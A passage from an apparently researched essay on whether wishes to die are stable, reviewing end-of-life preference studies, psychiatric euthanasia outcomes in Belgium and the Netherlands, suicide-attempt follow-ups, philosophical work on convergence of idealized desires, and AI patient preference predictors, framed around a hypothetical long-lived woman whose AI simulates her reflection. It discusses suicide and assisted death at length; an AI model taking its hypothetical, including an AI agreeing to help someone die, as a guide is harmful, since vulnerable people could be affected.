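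*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients and reached the opposite conclusion. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference.

Much of the conflict may come from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues called a patient unstable if she changed her answer even once, and the studies questioned patients between two and seven times. If 15 per cent of patients changed their answer between any two consecutive interviews, whether or not they had changed it before, 15 per cent would be classed as unstable after two interviews and about 62 per cent (1 − 0.85⁶) after seven, even though the patients were no more changeable. In the better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with about 7 percentage points more instability.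 A few studies erred in the other direction by counting patients who had dropped out as stable.

Neither review is mainly about wanting to die. In *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025) counted 48 measurements of preferences across 39 studies of older people. Only five concerned assisted death or a wish to die, while 26 concerned treatments. A man who refuses a breathing machine may still hope to live as long as he can without one. They also found little research on people over 80.

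### Whose wishes last?

Auriemma and colleagues found that preferences were more stable among people who had taken part in advance care planning, which can include writing an advance directive. Planning might make preferences more stable, or people with stable preferences might be more willing to plan. Newer evidence gives little support to the first explanation. Murali and colleagues report three randomized trials in which planning did not significantly affect how often preferences changed. In another study, patients who already had a plan were more likely to change where they wanted to die. Even a stable choice may partly reflect the default option on the form.

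The 2014 review also found that hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients changed their wishes less than older adults without a serious illness, perhaps because they had less to imagine about being ill. But getting sicker or better had no consistent effect, and the 2025 review found a lot of change among the seriously ill. In several of the studies it covered, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their wishes. Better information could remove that source of instability.

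There is stronger evidence that depression and pain are linked to considering death than that they predict whether the thought will last. In the American study, 19.5 per cent of patients with depressive symptoms had considered an assisted death, compared with 8.7 per cent of those without. Among patients with moderate or severe pain, 13.5 per cent had considered it, compared with 7.6 per cent of other patients. But patients whose pain got worse between the interviews were not significantly more likely to start considering it.

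Of patients who felt unappreciated, 22 per cent had considered an assisted death, compared with 8.4 per cent of those who felt appreciated, a difference at least as large as that for either symptom. The Hospitalist's *Sense of Dignity Drives Will to Live Among Terminally Ill Patients* describes a later study of 189 patients with end-stage cancer, in which Chochinov's group found that hopelessness, loss of dignity and being a burden to others were all related to the will to live. These feelings could pass in a day or last for years, and we cannot learn which from a study that measures them once.

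### Requests on psychiatric grounds

Dutch and Belgian law allows doctors, under strict conditions, to end a patient's life at the patient's request for psychiatric suffering that is unbearable and untreatable. The outcomes of these requests are better evidence than survey answers, because the people involved had asked to die.

VRT NWS's *Belgians apply for euthanasia because of psychological suffering* gives the outcomes for 100 patients whom the psychiatrist Lieve Thienpont saw between 2007 and 2011. She and her colleagues published the cases in 2015. In *Patients requesting and receiving euthanasia for psychiatric disorders in the Netherlands*, Kammeraat, van Rooijen and colleagues (2023) examined the files of 1,122 people who applied to a specialist centre in The Hague. In *Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People*, Schweren, Rasing and colleagues (2025) studied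 397 applications to the same centre from people under 24, so the two Dutch groups overlap.

| Outcome | Belgium, 100 patients | Netherlands, 1,122 patients | Netherlands, under 24, 397 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted death | 35 | 154 | 12 |
| Applicant withdrew or postponed | 10, after approval | 249 | 188 |
| No approval | 52 | 653 | 178 |
| Suicide | 2, after approval | 41 | 17 |
| Other | 1 | 25 | 2 |

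Not every withdrawal reflects a change of mind. Of the 249 people who withdrew in the larger Dutch group, 84 said they no longer wanted to die and 82 had decided to continue with therapy. Another 21 left because the process took too long, and 49 gave no reason. Among the younger applicants, more than half of those who stopped did so before completing the application, and Schweren and colleagues suggest that some may not have managed the paperwork.

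Rejections are even weaker evidence about stability. The centre mostly turned people down because treatment might still help, not because they had wavered. Schweren and colleagues cite preliminary findings that the wish to die often persists after a rejection.

Of the 48 Belgian patients whose requests doctors approved, 13 did not have an assisted death. Eight postponed or cancelled it, and Thienpont and her colleagues report that having the option gave these patients enough peace of mind to go on living. They resemble the branches of Ada that want the option to die but do not want to die now. Two others withdrew under pressure from relatives, so they may still have wanted to die. Two died by suicide, and the remaining patient was in prison.

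How other people respond to a wish can also change it. *The impact of the euthanasia assessment procedure* describes interviews with Belgian adults who had asked for euthanasia on psychiatric grounds. Those whose doctors had ignored their requests felt worse, and some had considered suicide again. Some whose doctors had granted their requests described intense happiness. If Ada became calmer after her AI agreed to help her die, her calm might confirm her decision, or it might be a reason to ask whether she still needed to act on that decision.

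Later official figures mostly count deaths. Belgium recorded between 23 and 34 psychiatric cases a year from 2016 to 2019, according to *Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia in Mental Disorders*. The Netherlands had 88 in 2020, as *Physician Assisted Death for Psychiatric Suffering* reports, and 138 in 2023. The same Dutch overview estimates that about 95 per cent of requests are rejected, so a count of deaths leaves out nearly everyone who asked.

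### After a suicide attempt

Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not go on to die by suicide. National Right to Life News' *Terminally Ill Often Change Their Minds about Will to Live, Study Shows* (2013) reports that under 4 per cent have done so after five years, and 10 to 14 per cent after ten. These figures are only a rough guide, because the publisher campaigns against assisted dying and does not name the research behind them.

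This is good reason to treat a suicidal crisis as something a person can get through, and to help her do so. It is weaker evidence about what survivors want in later years, because someone can go on living and still sometimes wish she were dead. The evidence also comes only from survivors, and people who died at the first attempt may have had different wishes.

The Dutch files show that the wish can also return. Of the 1,122 applicants, 56 per cent had attempted suicide at least once. But people apply for euthanasia only if the wish has persisted or come back, so we cannot use these files to estimate how often that happens. Schweren and colleagues mention interviews in which patients described a persistent wish to die as stable and well considered, but being suicidal as a loss of control. If that distinction is sound, following people after a crisis may reveal little about a wish someone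 has held calmly for years.

### Answers nobody can collect

Anyone who has died by suicide or with a doctor's help is missing from a later interview, like the 48 branches of Ada that chose death in simulation. The American study shows how much missing people can matter. At the first interview, 100 patients had considered an assisted death, but only 71 of them are in the comparison, mainly because many patients died in between. The share of the 100 who changed their minds could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if the other 29 all kept considering it, to 65 per cent, if they all stopped.

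A better-timed interview could have collected an answer from those 29, but no interview could have established whether the 154 people in the larger Dutch group who had an assisted death would have been glad to live on. Perhaps some of them would have recovered the following year. We can't infer this from the people who withdrew, because withdrawing is what set them apart from those who died.

The closest substitute would be people with similar histories whose requests doctors refused. The Dutch centre does not reliably record what happens to applicants after it closes their files, and Schweren and colleagues call for long-term studies. Even such studies would share a weakness with the copies of Ada's branches that had no means to die, because being refused may itself change what people want.

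The evidence still supports some caution. Half of the dying patients who had considered an assisted death stopped considering it within months, and 84 Dutch applicants withdrew because they no longer wanted to die. If doctors had acted on what these people first said, they would have ended lives that the people later wanted to continue, or at least did not want to end. Several laws require a waiting period partly for this reason.

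But some people's wish to die lasts. In the American study, 35 of the 71 patients were still considering an assisted death. In the Dutch files, 73 per cent of those who had an assisted death had been in psychiatric treatment for more than ten years, though they had not necessarily wanted to die for that long. Only three applicants withdrew just before the planned death, but by then the process, which takes two years on average, had probably filtered out many people whose wish was going to fade.

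### Why Ada is different

Ada is not dying, breathless or in pain. If her AI also looked carefully for depression and found none, it would have ruled out most of the best-supported reasons for expecting her wish to fade. The patients' changes of mind would then no longer be good evidence about whether she would change hers, though this would not show that her wish was right.

The longest study in the 2025 review lasted six years, while Ada has lived for 400. We do not know whether a wish that lasts six years would last sixty, because hardly anyone who is seriously ill lives another sixty years. If the AI called her wish unstable after a single change, as the reviewers did with patients, it would almost certainly call it unstable eventually. Suppose it asks her every day, and each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that she has a bad or unusually good day and gives the opposite answer. Over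 a century, or about 36,500 days, the chance of at least one such answer is 97 per cent.

These studies also follow each person along only one path, so they can measure how stable a person's wishes are but not whether different paths would converge. Ada could reach a verdict in the first week of every branch and never change it, yet the branches could still split 48 to 52. A patient whose will to live rises and falls every day might reach the same verdict in every branch, if each lasted long enough that the bad nights no longer determined the answer.

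Centenarians are the people closest to Ada in age, though they are still three centuries younger. *To Live or Die* compared people aged 100 and over who wanted to live longer with those who did not. Among those who did not, half were often or always in pain and 87.5 per cent had no friend to confide in. Among those who did, the figures were 23 per cent and 43 per cent. The researchers questioned people only once, so they could not tell whether isolation had weakened the wish to live or people who had lost interest in life had let their friendships go. Ada is in good health, but she could still be isolated. Her AI could check whether the branches in which she favours death are also the ones in which she has nobody to talk to.

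## Could better reflection bring the verdicts together?

If Ada's branches disagree because some are lonely, misinformed or short of time, better reflection should bring them closer. The philosopher Michael Smith went further in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and argued that all fully rational agents would want the same things. Ada's branches all start from the same person and only have to agree with one another, so they might converge even if rational agents in general would not.

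### Why rational agents might agree

Smith's fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) explains that correct deliberation includes imagining the options properly, being free of depression and apathy, and wanting one's desires to be coherent and justified. Smith took much of this from Bernard Williams, who wrote "The Makropulos Case", but added the claim that everyone who met these conditions would agree.

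In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains why he originally counted something as desirable only if everyone who reasoned well would desire it. We can criticize a belief for being false, but a basic desire is neither true nor false, so a perfectly coherent set of desires could still be idiosyncratic. Smith thought morality could not be objective if what is desirable varied with such idiosyncrasies. He now says this requirement was the wrong solution. He still thinks all reflective agents are subject to the same moral requirements, but he derives them from what it is to be an agent.

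The blog post *Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends the original claim by arguing that we have as much reason to expect coherent desires to converge as we have for coherent a priori beliefs (beliefs we can justify by reasoning alone). This is a fair challenge to anyone who finds convergence obvious for a priori beliefs but absurd for desires. But mathematicians have a long record of agreeing about which proofs are valid, and philosophers have no such record on whether to live for ever.

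### Correcting the facts

Some disagreements about death would end if everyone knew the facts. *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Ada's branches might similarly disagree because they expect different amounts of boredom or illness, or because only some of them believe in an afterlife.

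Correcting such errors can change many verdicts without changing the split much. Suppose 20 of the 48 branches that favour death do so only because they wrongly expect Ada to lose all her interests within fifty years. Suppose also that 15 of the 52 that favour life do so only because they wrongly expect a dead friend to be restored. Once the AI corrects both mistakes, 35 branches change sides, but the split between death and life moves only from 48–52 to 43–57. The AI has then learned that the remaining disagreement does not rest on those two mistakes.

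The AI can't correct every belief in this way. It may have no evidence that would settle whether there is an afterlife. Two branches may know exactly how much Ada will remember and how far her character will change in a thousand years, and still disagree about whether the survivor will be Ada. If the answer depends partly on what she cares about in survival, more facts won't settle it.

Ada's wish to be better might also reduce her spread. In Yudkowsky's example, someone cannot decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person. Ada's branches might likewise agree if she were less proud or less afraid. Yudkowsky includes growing up together because people influence one another, and because he wants to capture the social forces that make them kinder. He does not claim that it would reduce spread, but it could do so if some of Ada's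 branches favour death only out of loneliness.

Yudkowsky also guesses that people's volitions are more likely to converge when the need is obvious. This might apply to a plague, but Ada has no such need. He thinks it unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory of morality for us to discover, and expects people will have to answer some questions by making a decision.

### What the branches would have to agree about

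All 100 branches may want Ada to have a good life and avoid a serious mistake. Sobel would call this thin agreement, like the agreement between two people who both want to listen to music. Their agreement would be thicker if both wanted to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud. The AI needs the branches to agree on something specific enough to settle whether Ada should die.

Smith allowed for differences in taste. A beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that each should go to the bar that serves what he likes. Ada's branches might agree in the same way that she should go on if she still has an appetite for life, and stop if she has lost it for good. They would then disagree only about Ada's appetite, which the AI could investigate.

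But some of Ada's preferences may be ideals rather than tastes. Sobel takes this distinction from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and wants not to be cruel even if he someday wants to be. One branch might treat endurance as an ideal and want Ada to go on even if she loses her appetite for life. Another might admire people who leave life while they still enjoy it.

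Sobel points out that full convergence would require agents to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to share the same ideals, including personal ideals that nobody thinks reason requires. A branch can want Ada to be someone who can let go without believing that other people are mistaken to hold on, so correcting its false beliefs may not change that ideal.

Sobel also denies that people need to agree in order to have reasons. He has a reason to choose chocolate ice cream because he likes it, even though he could be rational without liking it. We can still argue about what reasons he has, because there is a fact about what he would want if he deliberated properly. This defence works well for disagreement between people, but less well for disagreement among Ada's branches. If some routes of proper deliberation would lead her to choose life and others would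 lead her to choose death, there may be no single thing she would want.

### Could coherent people stay different?

In 2009 the philosopher Sharon Street argued that "ideally coherent eccentrics" are possible. One is Derek Parfit's man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. Street argues that if he has all the facts and his desires are consistent, we cannot show that he is mistaken by his own standards. The example counts against Smith's claim about all rational agents, but Ada's branches share a human starting point and need not become anything like this man.

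Forethought doubts that a shared starting point would keep people together. It compares them to two walkers who leave the same spot and are still close after 10 metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. In a purely random walk, the typical distance between the walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps. If every step also took each walker a tenth of the way back towards a common point, that distance would eventually stop growing. If the random part of each step also shrank towards nothing, they would meet. The comparison therefore assumes that nothing draws people together as they reflect, and Smith and Street disagree about whether anything does.

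A forum post called *CEV* makes a similar point about ideologies. A Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours alike, but they would design very different universes, so agreement gets harder the further we extrapolate. One reply suggests that extrapolation should mostly use people's responses to concrete situations rather than these abstract plans. This might help in Ada's case, because her choice is about one life that the AI can describe in detail. Her reasons could still be abstract, for example if she believes that every life needs an ending.

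Forethought also lists choices that reflection leaves open, such as how much weight to give first intuitions against simple principles, and how far a person will let reflection move her from her present views. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether everyone would aim for the same narrow range of excellent futures, which would require people to make nearly identical choices. But Ada's question has only two answers. If one branch values her next century at 5 and another at 50, where 0 is no better than death, they disagree widely about its value but both favour life.

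Some of these differences will change the verdict if Ada's century is worth close to 0. An even split could mean that half the branches value it at 1 and half at −1, or that half value it at 50 and half at −50. In the first case, every branch thinks little is at stake, and the AI can find this out by asking each branch for a value as well as a yes or no.

### Is any procedure privileged?

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains his doubts about hypothetical selves with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in a particular place in its program. Engineers could give Clippy more knowledge and check that the goal was still there. People's values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits instead of being written down somewhere. The idealizing procedure has to sort them out, so nobody can test it simply by checking that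 the values stayed the same.

Carlsmith first asks whether we could choose a procedure without relying on the person's attitudes. He finds full information the most attractive candidate, because it prevents mistakes about how to get what one wants. But Ada could have full information and still not know how to weigh curiosity against completeness. Adding empathy, vivid imagination or a calm mood might settle more conflicts, but each addition favours some values over others. We could also borrow standards from science, such as a preference for simple theories. That preference may help scientists find a truth that exists independently of their methods, but on the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no truth about Ada's values until the procedure produces its answer.

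The AI could instead use whatever procedure Ada now favours. But she may be torn between several, and telling her to choose by the best procedure would be like telling a group to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. Even if she has a clear favourite, she could be mistaken about it, and she might change her mind on learning that it would make her give up something she cherishes.

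The AI cannot choose a procedure by asking which one an idealized Ada would choose, because it must already have chosen a procedure to find the idealized Ada. Nor can it rely on Ada's endorsement of the procedure she went through, since she might endorse whichever one was used. Suppose Ada reflects alone, concludes that she should die, and says that solitude cleared her mind. If she had reflected among friends, she might have concluded that she should live and credited their company with clearing her mind.

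More checking does not remove the circularity. Any limit on the checking looks like one that a better procedure would relax. If ten copies of Ada reviewed each step for a thousand years, Carlsmith would ask why a hundred copies should not review it for longer.

Carlsmith accepts that different procedures might converge anyway, or agree enough to be useful. He doubts that any of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks. Likewise, the agreement among the 93 branches that Ada should keep the option to die is informative even if no procedure is privileged. But he also thinks a person can reject her idealized self even when every procedure leads to it. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a related view that a future with inhuman values could seem to lack what we care about now, however much moral reflection it contained.

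His argument is strongest against the theory that idealization makes things good for a person. If idealization only helps identify what is already good for them, one procedure may do this best, but the AI would still need a way to tell which one.

### Four repairs

The AI could randomize the order of the arguments, much as Sobel's ice-cream testers vary the order of the flavours. Suppose 70 per cent of branches favour death if they hear the boredom argument first, and 26 per cent do if they hear the variety argument first. An AI that chose the order could steer the verdict to either result. Tossing a coin for each branch would prevent this, and about 48 per cent of branches should then favour death.

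However, each branch still depends on the order it received, so the disagreement remains. Someone also has to decide what counts as one argument. If the list contains three versions of the boredom argument and two of the variety argument, and the AI picks one at random to come first, boredom comes first 60 per cent of the time. The expected share for death is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 26 = 52.4 per cent, so the majority switches to death.

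Letting the branches debate can remove a disagreement that exists only because one branch noticed a mistake or found an argument that another missed. But the AI has to decide which branch speaks first, how long the debate lasts, and whether the branches can see each other's votes. The branches may also agree under social pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which renounced polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so a change that began under pressure can end in sincere belief. But a reply to *CEV* notes that social life brings people's behaviour into line much faster than their values, so branches that announce the same verdict may still want different things.

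Letting Ada choose the procedure prevents the AI or its designers from imposing their own idea of good reflection, but it leaves open what she should know when she chooses. If the AI tells her which verdict each procedure will probably reach, she can pick the one that grants her request. Forethought compares reflection constrained in this way to politicians choosing advisers who already share their outlook. If the AI hides the likely verdicts, it withholds information that could give her good reason to distrust a procedure. The AI also has to decide whether she may change her mind after seeing the result.

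**Excluding manipulated branches.** If an image hacked a branch's brain, or a speaker could have talked it into anything, excluding that branch removes a difference unrelated to Ada's reasons. Other cases are harder. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may call it brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it gave her insight. If a book about completed lives affected Ada in a similar way, the AI would have to decide whether to rely on her judgment from before or after she read it.

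The AI might exclude any influence that would have worked regardless of its content. But Carlsmith points out that people become attached to whichever town or family they grow up in. A strict version of the rule could exclude Ada's love for her friends, since she might have loved other people just as much if she had met them instead. The rule would also miss manipulation that works because of its content.

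### Slow agreement or lasting disagreement?

To tell whether the branches are converging, the AI needs to track how the split between verdicts changes and whether a branch's starting point still predicts its verdict. Suppose half the branches hear the boredom argument first, the other half hear the variety argument first, and every branch eventually hears every argument. The table shows the percentage of branches that favour death at year 50 and three possible results at year 5,000.

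| First argument | After 50 years | Later: agreement | Later: split, but order no longer matters | Later: split, and order still matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 70 | 2 | 48 | 70 |
| Variety | 26 | 2 | 48 | 26 |
| All branches | 48 | 2 | 48 | 48 |

The overall split is the same in the last two columns, so it can't show whether the order still matters. If order no longer matters but the branches remain split, the AI should check whether individual branches keep changing their verdicts. If they do, they have not settled. If they don't, chance events may have led the branches to different verdicts.

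Slow agreement can look like lasting disagreement for a long time. Suppose 48 of 100 branches are on the losing side after 50 years, and 36 after 100 years. If the number keeps falling by a quarter each time the period doubles, it will be 27 after 200 years and about 20 after 400. If it is instead levelling off at 24, it might be 30 after 200 years and 27 after 400. Chance could easily account for the difference between 27 and 30 at 200 years, but the difference would be clear if the same percentages appeared among 10,000 branches.

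The AI could also give a branch that favours life the experiences of one that favours death, and vice versa. If both then agreed, each had been missing something. If most branches still disagreed after this exchange, could name no factual mistake on the other side, and had stopped changing their verdicts over much longer runs, that would be good evidence that the disagreement would last. It would not be proof, because another argument might still change their verdicts.

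### Agreement that the procedure created

If the branches agree unanimously after a debate, the agreement may be due more to the debate than to anything about Ada. Suppose each of 100 branches has a 48 per cent chance of favouring death when it reflects alone, and all of them then adopt the majority view. About 31 per cent of such groups would start with a majority for death and about 62 per cent with a majority for life, and the rest would be tied. Every group without a tie would end in complete agreement, but its verdict would depend on a small chance difference in the initial split. The AI should therefore treat a unanimous group as one piece of evidence, not a hundred, and compare it with groups that had no contact with it.

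Repeating a procedure until it gives a welcome answer would make this worse. Someone who wanted a unanimous verdict for death would have about a 67 per cent chance of getting one within three debates. Yudkowsky calls it "gerrymandering" when designers search through several workable designs for one that suits them. He would allow programmers about three attempts at a design for humanity's volition, but three attempts would give them a great deal of influence over Ada's verdict.

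Separate groups can still share a bias if they all follow the same procedure. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay observes that some kinds of idealized reflection pause the outside world, so nobody urgently needs help. Suppose Ada wants to live mainly when people depend on her. Every group might then agree that she should die, because none of them included anyone who needed her. The AI could test this by having some branches reflect while caring for a friend.

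The branches could also agree because they all adopted the same idea. Forethought considers the possibility of ideas that almost everyone adopts after encountering them, and that then make people less likely to change their minds again. If one of these ideas favoured death, varying the order of arguments would not expose it, because every branch would encounter it eventually. The AI could keep the idea from some branches and see whether they reached a different verdict. But those branches would lack information the others had, so their disagreement would not show whether the idea was a trap or a good argument.

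## Can present AI systems extrapolate a choice between life and death?

No present AI system extrapolates a volition in the full sense. Nobody has built anything like Ada's AI, which can take a model of her mind through centuries of new arguments and experiences. The nearest existing work is on predicting which treatment a patient would choose if illness or injury had not left her unable to decide. These are often choices between life and death, such as whether doctors should try to restart her heart. But the predictors are designed to recover preferences the patient already had, not to work out what she would want if she knew more or were more the person she wishes to be.

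### From a survey to a digital twin

When a patient cannot decide, doctors usually ask a relative to choose as the patient would have. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed helping relatives with a patient preference predictor, a statistical model based on a survey of the general population. Most of the survey's 110 to 130 questions would be about the respondent, including her education, religion, health and attitude to death. Others would ask whether she would want treatment in situations that differ in how impaired her mind already is, how burdensome the treatment is, and how likely, how good and how lasting the result would be.

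The model would then identify which characteristics go with which choices. Rid and Wendler's example is a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. A doctor would enter these facts, and the model would use the answers of people like her to predict which option she would most likely prefer. Rid and Wendler would use the predictor only when both the patient's wishes and the medically best option are unclear.

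Critics objected that a patient's treatment should depend on her own values and not on those of people who resemble her. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalized version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would be a language model further trained on text by or about one patient, such as her emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Relatives' answers could fill gaps. The P4 would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strong and certain these preferences are.

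The training data partly determines which version of the person the P4 represents. Earp and colleagues would respect a patient's request to leave out social media posts that are more than a decade old and no longer reflect her values. A P4 trained on letters Ada wrote before her closest friend died might predict that she wants to live, while one trained on her later letters might predict that she wants to die.

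### How well do relatives guess?

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize a 2006 review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates, mostly relatives, guessed their answers. The 2,595 surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, they were right 79 per cent of the time when the question concerned the patient's current health, but only 58 per cent when it concerned dementia. So they did worse when they had to imagine the patient greatly changed, as extrapolation usually requires.

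A newer review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, puts surrogates' median accuracy at 71 per cent, with a range of 33 to 100 per cent. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that talking about the subject beforehand makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but does not clearly make them more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want any life-saving treatment that offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent. These scenarios were probably easier than average. Still, the result shows that a predictor can score well when most people want the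 same thing, even without using any information about the individual.

### Tests of AI predictors

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a machine-learning model, apparently not a language model, that predicted whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. It was based on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. Its best average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and it did better at this than the participants' partners.

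Language models have reached similar scores on simpler choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects, and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with about 70 per cent accuracy. It made more mistakes when the treatments differed less obviously, and Ada's decision may also be a close one.

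The same team used 605 synthetic kidney patients in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026). GPT-4 predicted with 75.5 per cent accuracy which of two donor kidneys a patient would accept after seeing one earlier choice, and with 80 per cent accuracy after seeing five. It sometimes predicted the answer to the wrong question until the researchers rewrote the prompt.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a personal adviser. Fifteen people told a system based on GPT-4o about their values, then said whether they would want resuscitation in each of five imagined situations. They saw the system's recommendation and reasons only after choosing. They agreed with the recommendation in 65 of the 75 cases (86.7 per cent).

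That figure overstates how well the system predicted people's choices. In nine of the 65 cases, the person had originally chosen the opposite and agreed only after reading the recommendation. The system had therefore matched 56 of the original choices, or 75 per cent. Giving everyone the most common answer for each situation would have matched 53. Of the 19 mismatches, 13 were recommendations to resuscitate someone who had refused it. With only 15 people, these differences could be due to chance. The nine changes of mind also suggest that if an AI explains its prediction to Ada before she answers, her agreement may partly result from the explanation.

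None of these tests compared a prediction with what a seriously ill patient later chose. Newer models than GPT-4 and GPT-4o may do better, but their predictions would still be hard to check. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that if doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4.

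### The simulator's own order and framing effects

Irrelevant details in the phrasing of a prompt can change a language model's prediction. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues accept that current models are susceptible to such framing effects, but reply that people have similar weaknesses and that better prompting may help, for instance by combining answers to several versions of a question. This could make the prediction more stable, but not necessarily right about the person.

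The order of examples seems to have mattered less in Cheng and colleagues' cancer experiment. When they chose the sample questions at random instead of using a fixed set, GPT-4's average accuracy barely changed, although the results varied more. They did not test whether the order of *arguments* would change a simulated person's mind, which matters most for Ada's branches.

Models may also be poor at imitating one person. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's choices about who should get a kidney and asked them to predict that person's other choices. The examples brought little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82 per cent accuracy when people had to choose, and 76 per cent when they could be undecided, so the examples contained useful information. The researchers also found that a model's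 random variation did not resemble the variety among real people. If it doesn't resemble the variety among Ada's possible courses of reflection either, the branches could differ too much or too little.

### Is the spread Ada's or the simulator's?

Random mistakes by the simulator would push any result towards an even split, so a poor simulator would tend to make Ada look more undecided than she would be on reflection. Suppose it gets 30 per cent of branches wrong, whichever answer is correct. Even if Ada would always conclude that she should live, about 30 of 100 branches would favour death. A reported split of 48 to 52 would correspond to a true split of 45 to 55, since 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 55 = 48.

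Repeated runs could show how much of the spread comes from the simulator. The AI would fix everything that happens to Ada in a branch, run that branch several times, and change one feature of the simulation at a time.

| What the AI changes | What a different verdict suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the random numbers | Chance in the simulator, or in Ada |
| The wording of a prompt or the order of answer options, with the meaning unchanged | A framing or order effect in the simulator, or in Ada |
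| The language model, or the records used to train it | A bias in at least one version of the simulator |
| The order in which simulated Ada hears the arguments | Path dependence in Ada, if the simulator has passed the other tests |

If each branch favours death in about half of 20 identical runs, the AI can infer almost nothing from the 48 to 52 split about the effect of different routes. Chance does not explain the split if 48 branches favour death in nearly every run and the other 52 in hardly any.

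When identical runs give different answers, the simulator may be noisy or the person's choices may really be partly random, and the runs alone can't show which. The AI could estimate how much of the variation is Ada's by asking the living Ada some harmless questions twice, a few weeks apart. If she gives the same answer 95 per cent of the time but her simulation does so only 75 per cent of the time, most of the simulation's inconsistency probably comes from the simulator. The AI could similarly test the effect of wording by asking comparable people the same question in different words.

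Repeated runs cannot expose a bias they all share, such as a tendency to favour keeping people alive or to give too much weight to the first argument. Using different models could expose it, unless they all learned the same bias from similar training data. Sharadin also points out, in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, that there may be several reasonable ways to decide what information a predictor should use and how to weigh it. Two carefully built simulations of Ada could therefore disagree without either containing an obvious error.

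The AI could use less serious questions to test whether its simulations exaggerate order effects. It could randomly assign a large group of volunteers to hear two arguments in different orders, simulate the same people, and compare the results. If order changed the answers of 5 per cent of the people but 30 per cent of the simulations, the AI would have good reason to distrust a large order effect in Ada's branches.

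A good simulator should also change its answer when a person's values change. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), researchers gave four families of language models medical cases with different statements about the patient's values, such as that the patient cares more about quality of life than length of life. They asked each model to rate how aggressive its recommended treatment was. The same design could test both whether a simulation of Ada responds to her values and whether it ignores changes in wording.

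### Prediction is not consent

Even a perfect prediction that someone would agree to something is not her agreement. She may want to make the decision herself, or leave it to her husband without anyone guessing what she would say. She may also have no settled preference for a model to predict.

Earp and colleagues are concerned with patients who cannot consent, so the alternative to a good prediction is often a worse prediction. The P4 is also meant to predict how much the patient would want her family involved. In 2026 they discussed another proposal, in which the P4 drafts an advance directive and the person approves or edits it while she still can. This would answer much of the objection, because the person would make the final decision herself.

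The reply about patients who cannot consent does not apply to Ada, who can speak for herself. If a model predicts from her letters that she wants to live, but she says she wants to die, her statement is normally better evidence of what she wants now. An extrapolation could still differ from her statement without being wrong, because it concerns what she would want after reflection. But if a simulation of Ada agrees to die, the actual Ada has not thereby consented.

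### Accurate about which preferences?

A model that correctly predicts what people want now can be wrong about what they would want if they understood the facts. In Macchi and Zulato's lung cancer experiment, presenting death rates more clearly raised the share choosing surgery from 22 to 71 per cent. If the readers of the two versions were otherwise alike, a model that perfectly predicted answers to the confusing version would be wrong about at least 49 per cent of that version's readers once they had seen the clearer one. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the related problem that predicting what a person now wants for a future illness is different from predicting what she will want when she has it.

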